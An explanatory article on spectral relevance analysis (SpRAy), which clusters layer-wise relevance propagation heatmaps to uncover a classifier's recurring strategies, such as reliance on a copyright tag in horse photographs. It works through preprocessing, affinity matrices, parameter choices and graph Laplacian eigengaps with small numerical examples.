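# Spectral relevance analysis: clustering relevance heatmaps to find a classifier's recurring strategies

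## Why heatmaps are clustered, and the ideas the method needs

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is a method for finding out what a trained classifier bases its decisions on across a whole dataset. It starts with relevance heatmaps, each of which scores every pixel of one image for its contribution to the classifier's output. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of separate images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced the method in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). "Spectral" refers to spectral clustering, an established way of grouping items using the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix built from their similarities.

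### What a test score leaves out

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its score on images not used in training. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined one that reached 80.45 percent average precision (a measure of how well it ranks pictures of a class above all others) on the horse class of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A deep neural network reached 81.60 percent. But the first classifier relied on a source tag, a small copyright mark on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag from such a photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse.

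This problem can't be seen in the two scores. Someone comparing the models class by class would have noticed birds, where they scored 45.90 and 80.77 percent, and overlooked horses. The test images didn't expose the problem either, because they came from the same collection as the training images and carried the tag about as often. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the general pattern that test data often share the misleading correlations of the training data, so the score stays high until the model is tested on images from another source. Lapuschkin and colleagues agree that a large and varied enough test would expose the fault in principle, but reply that images can vary in far too many ways to cover and that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative.

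This kind of failure is named after Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently vouched for him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answers, and Hans failed. He had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture. The 2026 paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares Hans with the horse classifier, since both gave answers that were correct but did not show how they had been produced.

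In machine learning, the *Clever Hans effect* occurs when a model performs well because it relies on unintended features that happen to correlate with the right labels. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, defines it in roughly this way and cites a medical example. Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some models classified COVID-19 as well as before.

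A *confounder* is a feature that accompanies a class in the data without any causal link to it. Watermarks and hospital markers are typical confounders, but a background colour or the size of the object can be one too. Delzer and Bender connect reliance on confounders to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn whichever cue is easiest to fit when several would do. A patch of text near the edge of a picture is easier to fit than a horse, which can face any way and stand anywhere.

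### From one heatmap to a strategy

In a heatmap of a tagged photograph, the relevance is concentrated on the tag, which reveals the problem, but the heatmap explains only that one decision. This would matter little in a linear model, which applies the same weights to every input. In a nonlinear model, the important features can change from image to image. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues show a network that relies on the wheelhouse to identify one ship and on the sails or bow to identify others. Averaging the heatmaps can work when a confounder stays in roughly the same place, as the source tag did. For the ships, though, the average highlights only the middle of the picture and doesn't show the wheelhouses or sails.

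Reading the heatmaps one by one can fail to reveal a confounder because, as Delzer and Bender point out, a model that depends on one can still produce sensible-looking heatmaps for the images that lack it. If a fifth of the images carry a tag, a random sample of ten will include no tagged images about 11 percent of the time. If one image in a hundred carries it, a sample of a hundred will include none about 37 percent of the time. Even when the sample includes tagged images, the reader may not notice the tag. In the 2019 work, a manual review of heatmaps from all 20 classes of the benchmark missed an artefact that clustering later revealed.

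Many methods that characterise a model as a whole have a different weakness. They measure how strongly the model responds to a named concept, so they can miss features nobody thought to name, such as the copyright tag in the horse images. Fraunhofer HHI's own page on the method, *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, says all global methods have this weakness, but some work without anyone naming features in advance. One of them searches for the input that maximises a class score.

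SpRAy is used to find what Lapuschkin and colleagues call prediction strategies, a level of analysis between the single decision and the whole model. A *strategy* is a recurring way of reaching a class decision, identified by the features the model relies on for a group of inputs. One class can have several strategies. In Delzer and Bender's example with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white, and the classifier recognised some zeros by their colour and others by their shape.

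This notion of strategy covers only which features matter, not what the model computes from them. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal explanation would recover the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no such explanation was available. The notion also applies to good and bad strategies alike. A *Clever Hans strategy* gives right answers by using a confounder, but in a dataset where tags accompany horses, a tag is evidence of a horse. Relying on the tag becomes a fault only when someone wants to recognise horses elsewhere. Clustering can reveal a strategy, but judging whether it is good requires information from outside the data.

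### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps in the 2019 work came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method, meaning a procedure that computes such scores. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had presented it four years earlier in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A neural network works forwards: each neuron takes the values of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. LRP then works backwards. It starts from the output score for a class and treats that score as a quantity to share out, called relevance. Each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

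$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the neurons of the upper layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of lower neuron $i$ to upper neuron $j$. In the simplest case, this is the value of $i$ times the weight between them. The fraction is $i$'s share of the total contribution to $j$. Summing over $j$ gives the relevance of $i$, and the calculation then repeats one layer down. The neurons in the bottom layer are pixels, and their relevance scores form the heatmap.

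A small network with two inputs, 1 and 2, and two hidden neurons, A and B, illustrates the arithmetic. The weights into A are 2 and 1, so A is 2 + 2 = 4. The weights into B are 3 and −1, so B is 3 − 2 = 1. The output is A plus twice B, which is 6. In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of 2. The two inputs contributed equally to A, so each receives 2 from it. Their shares of B are 3/1 and −2/1, so the first input receives 6 from B and the second receives −4.

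| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Input 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it, so the second input here was slight evidence against the class. The two scores add up to 6, the value of the output. This follows from the *conservation* property, by which relevance sums to the same amount in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this property to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since whatever flows into a neuron flows out again towards the layer below. They show that it holds for networks without bias terms,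 the constants a neuron may add to its sum. A bias can absorb some relevance, which then doesn't reach the pixels.

The rule becomes numerically unstable when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator.

Conservation also doesn't fully determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. For most layers of the networks that play Atari games, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that counts only positive contributions. Under this rule, B in the example passes both of its units to the first input and none to the second. The totals become 4 and 2, which still sum to 6, but the second input now counts as evidence for the output instead of against it, even though the network and the inputs are the same.

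Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy. One rule they constructed conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against the decision. The heatmaps in one SpRAy analysis should therefore all come from the same rule, or the clusters may only reflect which rule produced each heatmap. Other attribution methods give different heatmaps, and researchers dispute how faithful any of them are to the model.

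LRP had two practical advantages. It has versions for models other than neural networks, including the tag-reliant horse classifier, an older type of model built on Fisher vectors (long numerical summaries of local image patterns). It is also fast, which matters when every image needs its own heatmap. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Samek and colleagues measured 204 explanations per second with LRP and 2.4 with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image after another and records the drop in the score. At those rates, one heatmap for each of the 9,963 PASCAL photographs takes under a minute with LRP and more than an hour with occlusion.

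### Why not cluster the photographs?

As a comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the simpler approach of clustering the images in the horse class directly. The photographs grouped by scene and colour composition. A source tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects the distance between two photographs. In the heatmaps of the classifier that relied on the tag, those pixels carry much of the relevance, so clustering the heatmaps separated the tagged photographs from the rest.

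They also clustered the neural network's heatmaps for the same class, and no tag group appeared. This seems the more informative comparison. Heatmaps depend on what the model used, so clustering them can distinguish a model that uses the tag from one that ignores it. Clustering the photographs cannot do this, because the photographs are the same for every model.

Heatmaps can distinguish features only to the extent that the features lie in different places. Delzer and Bender note that concepts that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to tell apart in a pixel heatmap.

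### The procedure in outline

The 2019 procedure has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Compute a relevance heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Preprocess the heatmaps, bringing them to one shape and a smaller size.
3. Cluster them spectrally, from a matrix of their pairwise similarities.
4. Inspect the eigenvalues for an eigengap, a large step between successive values that suggests how many well-separated clusters there are.
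5. Optionally, draw a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together.

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the method as semi-automated. A person chooses the settings, including the propagation rule, the size of the reduced heatmaps and the measure of similarity. A computer can then produce the heatmaps, the clusters, the eigenvalues and the map automatically. The person then decides which eigengap to treat as meaningful and examines the clusters to work out what their members have in common.

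SpRAy grouped the horse classifier's heatmaps, but descriptions such as "detect a horse and rider" came from people who looked at the groups. The 2019 paper therefore overstates SpRAy's role when it credits the method with summarising the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". Delzer and Bender say that interpreting the clusters requires sufficient domain knowledge. Almost anyone can spot a copyright tag, but recognising a staining pattern peculiar to one laboratory, one of their examples of a medical confounder, takes someone who knows how laboratories stain tissue. Editing the tag out and running the classifier again confirmed the tag's role, but this check is not one of SpRAy's five steps, and someone has to suspect the tag first.

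## Downsampling the heatmaps and measuring how similar they are

Spectral clustering requires a measure of how similar each pair of heatmaps is. That measure depends on earlier decisions about which images to include, which output to explain, how to scale the scores and how far to shrink the heatmaps. Some of these decisions determine whether a strategy can form a cluster at all.

### Which images and which output

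Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps of the test photographs separately for each of the 20 PASCAL classes. They give no reason for this, but a mixed set would probably split by class, since horse heatmaps and boat heatmaps explain different outputs. A drawback is that an analyst has to find a confounder again in each class that shares it. Delzer and Bender clustered training and validation images instead of test images, because they wanted to label those images by confounder and then use the labels to correct the model.

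LRP starts from a single output, so one photograph has as many possible heatmaps as the network has outputs. A picture of a rider can be labelled both "horse" and "person", and the heatmaps for the two labels may differ. In a class-by-class analysis, the natural output to start from is the score for that class. The Atari networks instead have one output per action (in Breakout, the actions are go left, go right, fire and do nothing). The researchers computed the heatmap for the highest-scoring action in each frame, so successive frames can have heatmaps for different outputs.

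The choice of output also affects the signs of the relevance values. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to tell smiling faces from others, on images where the smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. A bold watermark was strong positive evidence for "smiling", and in one of their examples it received negative relevance for "not smiling". If an analyst mixes heatmaps for the two outputs, the same reliance on the watermark appears with opposite signs, and the heatmaps are far apart.

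The propagation rule also affects the signs in a heatmap. For the PASCAL neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1, so evidence against the class stays visible. The Fisher vector heatmaps also had both signs. That classifier recognised boats by the water around them, and the boats often received negative relevance because they blocked the view of the water. A rule that counts only positive contributions, like the one used for the games, would have hidden that negative relevance.

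### Sum pooling

The Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any shape, scaled so that the longer side is at most 480 pixels. Its heatmaps therefore vary in shape, and a 480 × 360 heatmap can't be compared pixel by pixel with a 360 × 480 one. The neural network accepts only squares, so the researchers had to make the photographs square before classifying them. This is riskier than reshaping a heatmap afterwards, because the classifier can learn to use whatever fills the added space.

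Pooling gives all the heatmaps one shape and makes them smaller. The 2019 analysis laid a regular grid of 20 × 20 cells over each heatmap and added up the relevance in every cell:

$$R_{\mathcal{P}} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} R_p$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pixels in one cell. In a 480 × 360 heatmap, each cell covers 24 × 18 pixels, so 172,800 scores become 400. The cells add up to the same total as the pixels, so the pooled heatmap still satisfies conservation. Ordinary image resizing, which the researchers used for the photographs in their comparison, doesn't guarantee this. It computes each new pixel from a few old ones and can miss a thin line of relevance.

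A set of 500 heatmaps contains 124,750 pairs. Pooling the heatmaps reduces the number of subtractions needed to compare every pair from about 21.6 billion at 480 × 360 pixels to about 50 million.

Pooling also makes the comparison less sensitive to small shifts in position. The usual measure of the difference between two heatmaps is the Euclidean distance $\|h_i - h_j\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values. Suppose two heatmaps each have a relevance of 1 on a single pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the two pixels are neighbours. The distance is √2, the same as if the pixels lay in opposite corners. After pooling, the two pixels usually fall in the same cell, which makes the distance 0.

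Random noise partly cancels as well. If each pixel has independent noise of typical size *s*, the noise in a 432-pixel cell has a typical size of about 21*s* (√432 ≈ 21), while relevance with the same sign and size in every pixel grows 432-fold. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that downsizing makes the results more robust but isn't strictly necessary, and that other grid sizes gave qualitatively the same results.

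Pooling discards all the detail inside a cell. A strip of text and a horse's hoof look the same after pooling if they fall in the same cell and carry equal relevance. If a feature straddles a grid line, pooling splits its relevance between two cells, and a small shift in the feature's position can move most of that relevance from one cell to the other.

In signed heatmaps, positive and negative relevance within a cell also cancel when pooled. If a cell contains water with a relevance of +0.5 and part of a boat with −0.4, its pooled score is 0.1, the same as for a cell with weak positive evidence and no negative evidence. An analyst could avoid this by pooling positive and negative relevance separately, but that would double the number of values.

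Downsampling removes more detail from the neural network's heatmaps than from the Fisher vector heatmaps. The Fisher vector heatmaps were already coarse, because the rule for that model spreads relevance evenly over the image patch each local feature came from. The neural network's heatmaps show fine outlines, which a 20 × 20 grid erases. The researchers went back to the full-size heatmaps to inspect the clusters.

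A finer grid keeps more detail. The criticaldata software documentation, *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, suggests 32 or 64 cells per side, which gives 1,024 or 4,096 numbers per heatmap.

### Putting the scores on one scale

By conservation, a heatmap's total is roughly the output score, so heatmaps of images that the classifier scores highly have larger values throughout. These differences in scale can hide differences in pattern. Suppose a heatmap pooled to four cells is (.1, .1, .7, .1). A second heatmap with the same pattern and twice the score is (.2, .2, 1.4, .2), at a distance of 0.72 from the first. A third with a different pattern, (.4, .4, .1, .1), is at a distance of 0.73 from the first. Without normalisation, doubling the score therefore changes the distance almost as much as changing the pattern does.

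There are several remedies, each with a weakness. To display the Atari heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided every score by the largest absolute score in the heatmap, which puts all values between −1 and 1, but one extreme pixel can then shrink all the others. Dividing by the total works well when all relevance is positive, but in a signed heatmap the total can be close to zero. A third option is to replace Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. criticaldata recommends starting with this option. The 2019 paper lists normalising as a preprocessing step but gives no formula for the PASCAL heatmaps.

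All three remedies discard the strength of the decision, so a photograph that the classifier barely recognised as a horse can end up next to one with a very high horse score. This is usually desirable for finding strategies, but it also means that a weak and perhaps accidental pattern counts as much as a strong one.

One can also rescale each feature across the whole dataset. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters measurements taken from language models, gives each column of its data a mean of zero and a variance of one, then shifts each row to a mean of zero. The paper does this because raw Euclidean distance is a poor basis for clustering when columns have different scales or are strongly correlated. Doing the same to pooled heatmaps would amplify cells that rarely receive relevance, such as the corners. That could make a tag in a corner easier to find, or it could amplify noise.

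### The same feature in two places

The distance between two pooled heatmaps compares each cell only with the cell in the same position. Suppose a classifier relies on horses' heads, and the head is on the left in one photograph and on the right in another. If all the relevance falls on the head, and the head fits in one cell, the two heatmaps are √2 apart, the largest possible distance between heatmaps that have no negative scores and each sum to 1. A heatmap with its relevance spread evenly over all 400 cells is only about 1.0 from each of them, so it is closer to both than they are to each other.

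SpRAy on pixel heatmaps is therefore best at finding features that stay in the same position from image to image, such as source tags and many other artefacts of how people collected or processed the images. Objects usually vary in position. In one of Delzer and Bender's test datasets, each image contains a small red square at a random position, and the square's brightness determines the class. A classifier that classified these images correctly would concentrate its relevance in a different place each time, so its heatmaps would scatter even though it had a single strategy.

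Lapuschkin and colleagues found that even the source tag produced two clusters, one of portrait photographs and one of landscape photographs. They don't explain the split, but making the pictures square would account for it. If a 360 × 480 portrait is centred on a 480 × 480 square, its left edge lies 60 pixels in, so a tag at that edge begins in the middle of the grid's third column. In a landscape photograph centred the same way, the tag begins at the left edge of the grid but sits two and a half rows higher. Stretching the pictures to fit the grid instead would also leave a difference, since a tag 120 pixels wide would span five columns in the landscape photograph and almost seven in the portrait. Most people would call "look for the tag" one strategy, so the number of clusters can overstate the number of strategies.

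*Less is More* (2024), which looks for compact explanations of image classifiers, similarly objects that clustering attribution maps by visual similarity cannot group a feature that appears in different orientations, such as the white wing stripe of a Bohemian waxwing in two photographs.

Alignment helps when every input shows the same kind of object with the same layout, as brain scans do. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues studied networks that separate patients with probable Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using three-dimensional MRI scans. The networks received each scan in the person's own coordinates. The researchers then warped the heatmaps to MNI152, a standard brain template, so that each position corresponded to roughly the same anatomy in everyone. They also reduced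 the resolution to 2 mm, which gave each new cell about five times the volume of an original one. This is a milder reduction than downsampling to a 20 × 20 grid.

They clustered both the warped and the unwarped heatmaps and got different groups. One of their three networks was trained with an extra penalty for relevance outside the brain, and only its warped heatmaps fell into groups that matched patients and healthy people.

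Warping can also hide strategies. For another network, trained on scans with the skull removed, the unwarped heatmaps formed groups that seemed to reflect the outline and volume of the brain. These groups merged after warping. Warping to a template is meant to remove differences in size and shape, so a strategy that depends on them can vanish from the clusters even though the network still uses it. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which seems a good reason to cluster both the warped and unwarped heatmaps, as they did.

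Photographs of horses have no common template. PASCAL supplies a box around each horse, and cropping the heatmaps to those boxes would line up the horses but cut away most of the source tags. Alignment requires deciding in advance which object matters, and a confounder is often elsewhere in the image. criticaldata advises against using SpRAy when heatmaps are poorly aligned across samples.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested two other kinds of preprocessing for future work. One is interpolation that acts as a low-pass filter, which blurs fine detail and keeps broad shapes. Blurred heatmaps overlap even when their features are slightly displaced, so the distance between them falls gradually as the features move closer. Blurring doesn't help when a head appears on opposite sides of two pictures.

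The second suggestion is a Fourier transform, which rewrites a heatmap as a sum of waves, each with a strength and an offset. Moving a pattern changes the offsets but not the strengths, provided the pattern wraps around at the edge. For example, the one-dimensional heatmaps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are a distance of 2 apart, but both have the wave strengths (2, 1.41, 0, 1.41). Comparing only the strengths would therefore group the two horses' heads together. But it would also ignore position, so a tag in the corner might be grouped with a fence rail of the same shape in the middle. Rotated or enlarged features would still look different. The 2019 paper calls the idea promising but reports no results with it. Later researchers have mostly clustered relevance from the network's hidden layers instead.

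### From distances to an affinity matrix

Small distances between heatmaps are more informative than large ones. Two pooled heatmaps that are very close have their relevance in the same places, but two that are far apart may reflect different strategies or the same strategy applied to an object in a different position. Spectral clustering works well here because it relies mainly on the small distances. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that items with a high similarity should really be related, but that it makes little difference whether two unrelated items have a similarity of 0.01 or 0.001.

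The *affinity matrix* W has one row and one column for each heatmap. The entry $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between heatmaps *i* and *j*, and it is never negative. W also describes a graph in which each heatmap is a point and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between points *i* and *j*, with 0 meaning no link. Clustering the heatmaps then means finding groups of points with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

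Lapuschkin and colleagues filled in the table with a nearest-neighbour rule:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } h_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This relation can be one-sided. An unusual heatmap always has *k* nearest neighbours, but it may not be among the nearest neighbours of any other heatmap. The method needs a symmetric table, so the researchers replaced each entry with the larger of the two:

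$$w_{ij} \leftarrow \max(w_{ij}, w_{ji})$$

Two heatmaps are then linked if either is a near neighbour of the other, so each heatmap has at least *k* links. The mutual nearest-neighbour graph is stricter and links two heatmaps only if each is a near neighbour of the other. Another option is to average the table with its transpose, as *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) does in a method for comparing two models. If the entries are 0 and 1, a one-sided link then has half the strength of a mutual one.

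The Gaussian kernel gives graded similarities instead:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so σ sets how far a neighbourhood reaches. Delzer and Bender describe a version that combines the two rules by keeping only the links to the *k* nearest neighbours and using the kernel to set their strength.

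### Six heatmaps worked through

Suppose an analyst has six heatmaps, each pooled to a 2 × 2 grid and scaled to sum to 1. The cells are listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

| Heatmap | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | .1 | .1 | .7 | .1 |
| $h_2$ | .1 | .2 | .6 | .1 |
| $h_3$ | .2 | .1 | .6 | .1 |
| $h_4$ | .4 | .4 | .1 | .1 |
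| $h_5$ | .5 | .3 | .1 | .1 |
| $h_6$ | .3 | .5 | .1 | .1 |

In the first three, most of the relevance is at the bottom left, where a source tag might be. In the other three it is in the top half, where a rider might be.

The differences between $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0, −.1, .1 and 0. Their squares add up to .02, and the square root is 0.14. Between $h_1$ and $h_4$ the differences are −.3, −.3, .6 and 0, the squares add up to .54, and the distance is 0.73. The full set of distances is:

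| | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_5$ | $h_6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $h_2$ | | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| $h_3$ | | | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| $h_4$ | | | | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| $h_5$ | | | | | 0.28 |

With *k* = 2, the nearest neighbours of $h_1$ are $h_2$ and $h_3$. Those of $h_5$ are $h_4$, at 0.14, and $h_6$, at 0.28. In fact every heatmap has both of its nearest neighbours in its own trio, which gives this affinity matrix:

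$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is already symmetric, so taking the larger of each pair of entries changes nothing. As a graph, it consists of two triangles with no link between them. We did not specify in advance that there were two groups, or that one of them involved the bottom left corner.

### Choosing k and σ

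The example is sensitive to *k*. Each heatmap has only two others in its trio, so with *k* = 3 its third neighbour must come from the other trio. Depending on how ties are broken, four or five links then join the two triangles, and the 0-or-1 rule gives them the same weight as the six links inside the triangles. With *k* = 5, every heatmap is linked to every other, and the graph contains no groups.

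More generally, a group needs at least *k* + 1 members to stand apart from the rest, which matters for rare confounders. If *k* is 6 and only five photographs in the class carry a certain mark, their heatmaps will link to heatmaps outside the group, however similar the five are to each other.

If *k* is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and von Luxburg warns that spectral clustering will then return those pieces as clusters, whether or not they are meaningful. With *k* = 1, the six heatmaps happen to stay in two groups under the rule that takes the larger entry, but they split into at least four under the mutual rule. Both $h_5$ and $h_6$ have $h_4$ as their nearest neighbour, but $h_4$ can be linked to only one of them, so the other is left unconnected. The first trio splits in the same way.

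Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to log(*n*), where *n* is the number of heatmaps. With natural logarithms, *k* is about 2 for the six heatmaps, 6 for a class of 300 and 8 for a class of 3,000. They took the setting from von Luxburg's tutorial, where its basis is narrower than the word "recommended" in the 2019 paper suggests. It rests on a theorem about random points drawn from a single connected region. As the number of points goes to infinity, the nearest-neighbour graph stays connected if *k* grows in proportion to log(*n*). The theorem doesn't fix the constant of proportionality, and von Luxburg says such results are of little help with a finite sample. She offers log(*n*) as a first approximation for very large graphs and advises trying out values by hand for smaller ones, such as the graph for a single PASCAL class.

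The six heatmaps show the corresponding errors of setting σ too low or too high. At σ = 0.2, the two groups are clear, because the similarities within each trio are 0.78, except for 0.37 between $h_5$ and $h_6$, and those across the trios are below 0.01. At σ = 0.03, even the closest pairs have a similarity of about 0.00001, so every heatmap is practically isolated. At σ = 2, all the similarities are between 0.93 and 1, so the groups disappear.

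One rule of thumb in the tutorial sets σ to about the average distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. For the six heatmaps with *k* = 2, that average is 0.19, which works well. Another rule sets σ to the longest link in the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. Here that link joins the two trios, so σ is 0.62. The similarities across the trios rise to between 0.48 and 0.61, which makes the trios much harder to tell apart. von Luxburg notes that the spanning-tree rule sets σ too high in this way when tight clusters lie far apart, and an analyst looking for a Clever Hans strategy hopes to find clusters like that.

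The right value of σ also depends on the earlier preprocessing. If every score doubles, all distances double, and σ has to double too. The nearest neighbours stay the same, so *k* needs no adjustment.

A single σ may also not suit all parts of the data. Heatmaps focused on a tag in one corner probably lie closer together than heatmaps of horses and riders in varied poses, and a σ narrow enough for the first group could break up the second. Nearest-neighbour graphs handle such differences better, which is one reason the tutorial recommends them as a first choice. *Towards Spectroscopy* links each point to its 45 nearest neighbours and also adjusts the kernel, replacing $2\sigma^2$ with $\sigma_x \sigma_y$, where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from point *x* to its own 45th neighbour. This widens neighbourhoods where points are sparse. With *k* = 45, though, a group needs at least 46 members to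 separate from the rest, and many confounders would appear in fewer photographs than that in a class of a few hundred.

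## What the eigenvalues and the eigengap say about the number of strategies

The affinity matrix W records which heatmaps resemble each other, but the number of groups is hard to read directly from it because the graph has so many links, at least 900 for a class of 300 photographs with *k* = 6. Spectral clustering therefore converts W into another matrix, the graph Laplacian, whose smallest eigenvalues indicate how many groups the graph contains and how well separated they are. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales the list.

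### Why zero eigenvalues count separate groups

The *degree* of a heatmap is the total weight of its links, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. Under the 0-or-1 rule this is just the number of links. The degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the simplest graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W$$

In the six-heatmap example with *k* = 2, every heatmap has two links, so L consists of two copies of the same block, one for each trio:

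$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&-1&-1\\ -1&2&-1\\ -1&-1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

To see what L measures, attach a number $x_i$ to each heatmap. Multiplying L by this list on both sides gives

$$x'Lx = \sum_i d_i x_i^2 - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} x_i x_j = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The second step works because a link of weight 1 between *i* and *j* contributes $x_i^2 + x_j^2$ to the first sum and $2x_i x_j$ to the second, and the difference is $(x_i - x_j)^2$. The factor of one half is needed because the sum over *i* and *j* includes every link twice. So $x'Lx$ is the sum, over all links, of the squared differences between the numbers at the two ends.

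This total can't be negative, so L has no negative eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is zero, the total for its eigenvector is also zero, so the two ends of every link have the same number, and so do all nodes joined by a path of links. In a connected graph, only a constant list such as (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) works, so L has one zero eigenvalue. The two trios have no link between them, so each can have its own number. The lists (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) both work, so L has two zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces, or *components*, of the graph.

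### The normalised version

Lapuschkin and colleagues define L in this way, but for the PASCAL classes they used a normalised form:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula divides the weight of each link by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, so a link counts for less when the heatmaps it connects have many other links. The number of zero eigenvalues still equals the number of components. In the example, all degrees are 2, so $L_{\text{sym}}$ is half of L, and the eigenvalues change from 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 to 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5.

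Lapuschkin and colleagues chose $L_{\text{sym}}$ partly because it allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. They don't explain why it does, but the reason is probably the scale of the eigenvalues. The average eigenvalue of L equals the average degree, which is higher in larger classes because *k* = log(*n*) gives each heatmap more links. $L_{\text{sym}}$ has only ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues average exactly 1 in every class, and they always lie between 0 and 2.

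There is also a statistical reason to normalise. When an eigenvalue of L is close to the smallest degree in the graph, its eigenvector tends to be almost zero everywhere except at one point, so it separates that point from the rest instead of separating groups. In an example by von Luxburg with four clusters and a Gaussian kernel, four eigenvalues of L were below the smallest degree when the kernel width was 1, three when it was 2, and only two when it was 5, too few to separate the four clusters. The normalised Laplacians don't have this problem. *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008), which studies how eigenvectors behave as the sample grows, recommends the normalised version whenever possible.

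$L_{\text{sym}}$ requires every heatmap to have at least one link, because the formula divides by the degrees. The 2019 nearest-neighbour rule guarantees this, but the mutual rule doesn't. Delzer and Bender used another normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1}W$, which has the same eigenvalues as $L_{\text{sym}}$. The choice between them therefore affects the clusters but not the eigengap.

### What happens when the groups touch

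Sets of real heatmaps seldom split into fully disconnected pieces. Suppose we add a link between $h_3$ and $h_4$, which are 0.62 apart and one of the closest pairs across the two trios. The graph then has a single component, so only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. The table compares this graph with three others built from the same heatmaps.

| Graph | Eigenvalues of $L_{\text{sym}}$ | Largest gap |
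| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate trios (*k* = 2) | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, after the second |
| One link added between the trios | 0, 0.205, 1.167, 1.5, 1.5, 1.629 | 0.962, after the second |
| Five links between the trios (*k* = 3) | 0, 0.772, 1, 1.241, 1.404, 1.583 | 0.772, after the first |
| All pairs linked (*k* = 5) | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, after the first |

With one added link, the second eigenvalue rises only to 0.205, and the largest gap still follows it. The *eigengap heuristic* generalises this by setting the number of clusters to *m* if the first *m* eigenvalues are small and the next one is much larger. There is no fixed threshold for "small".

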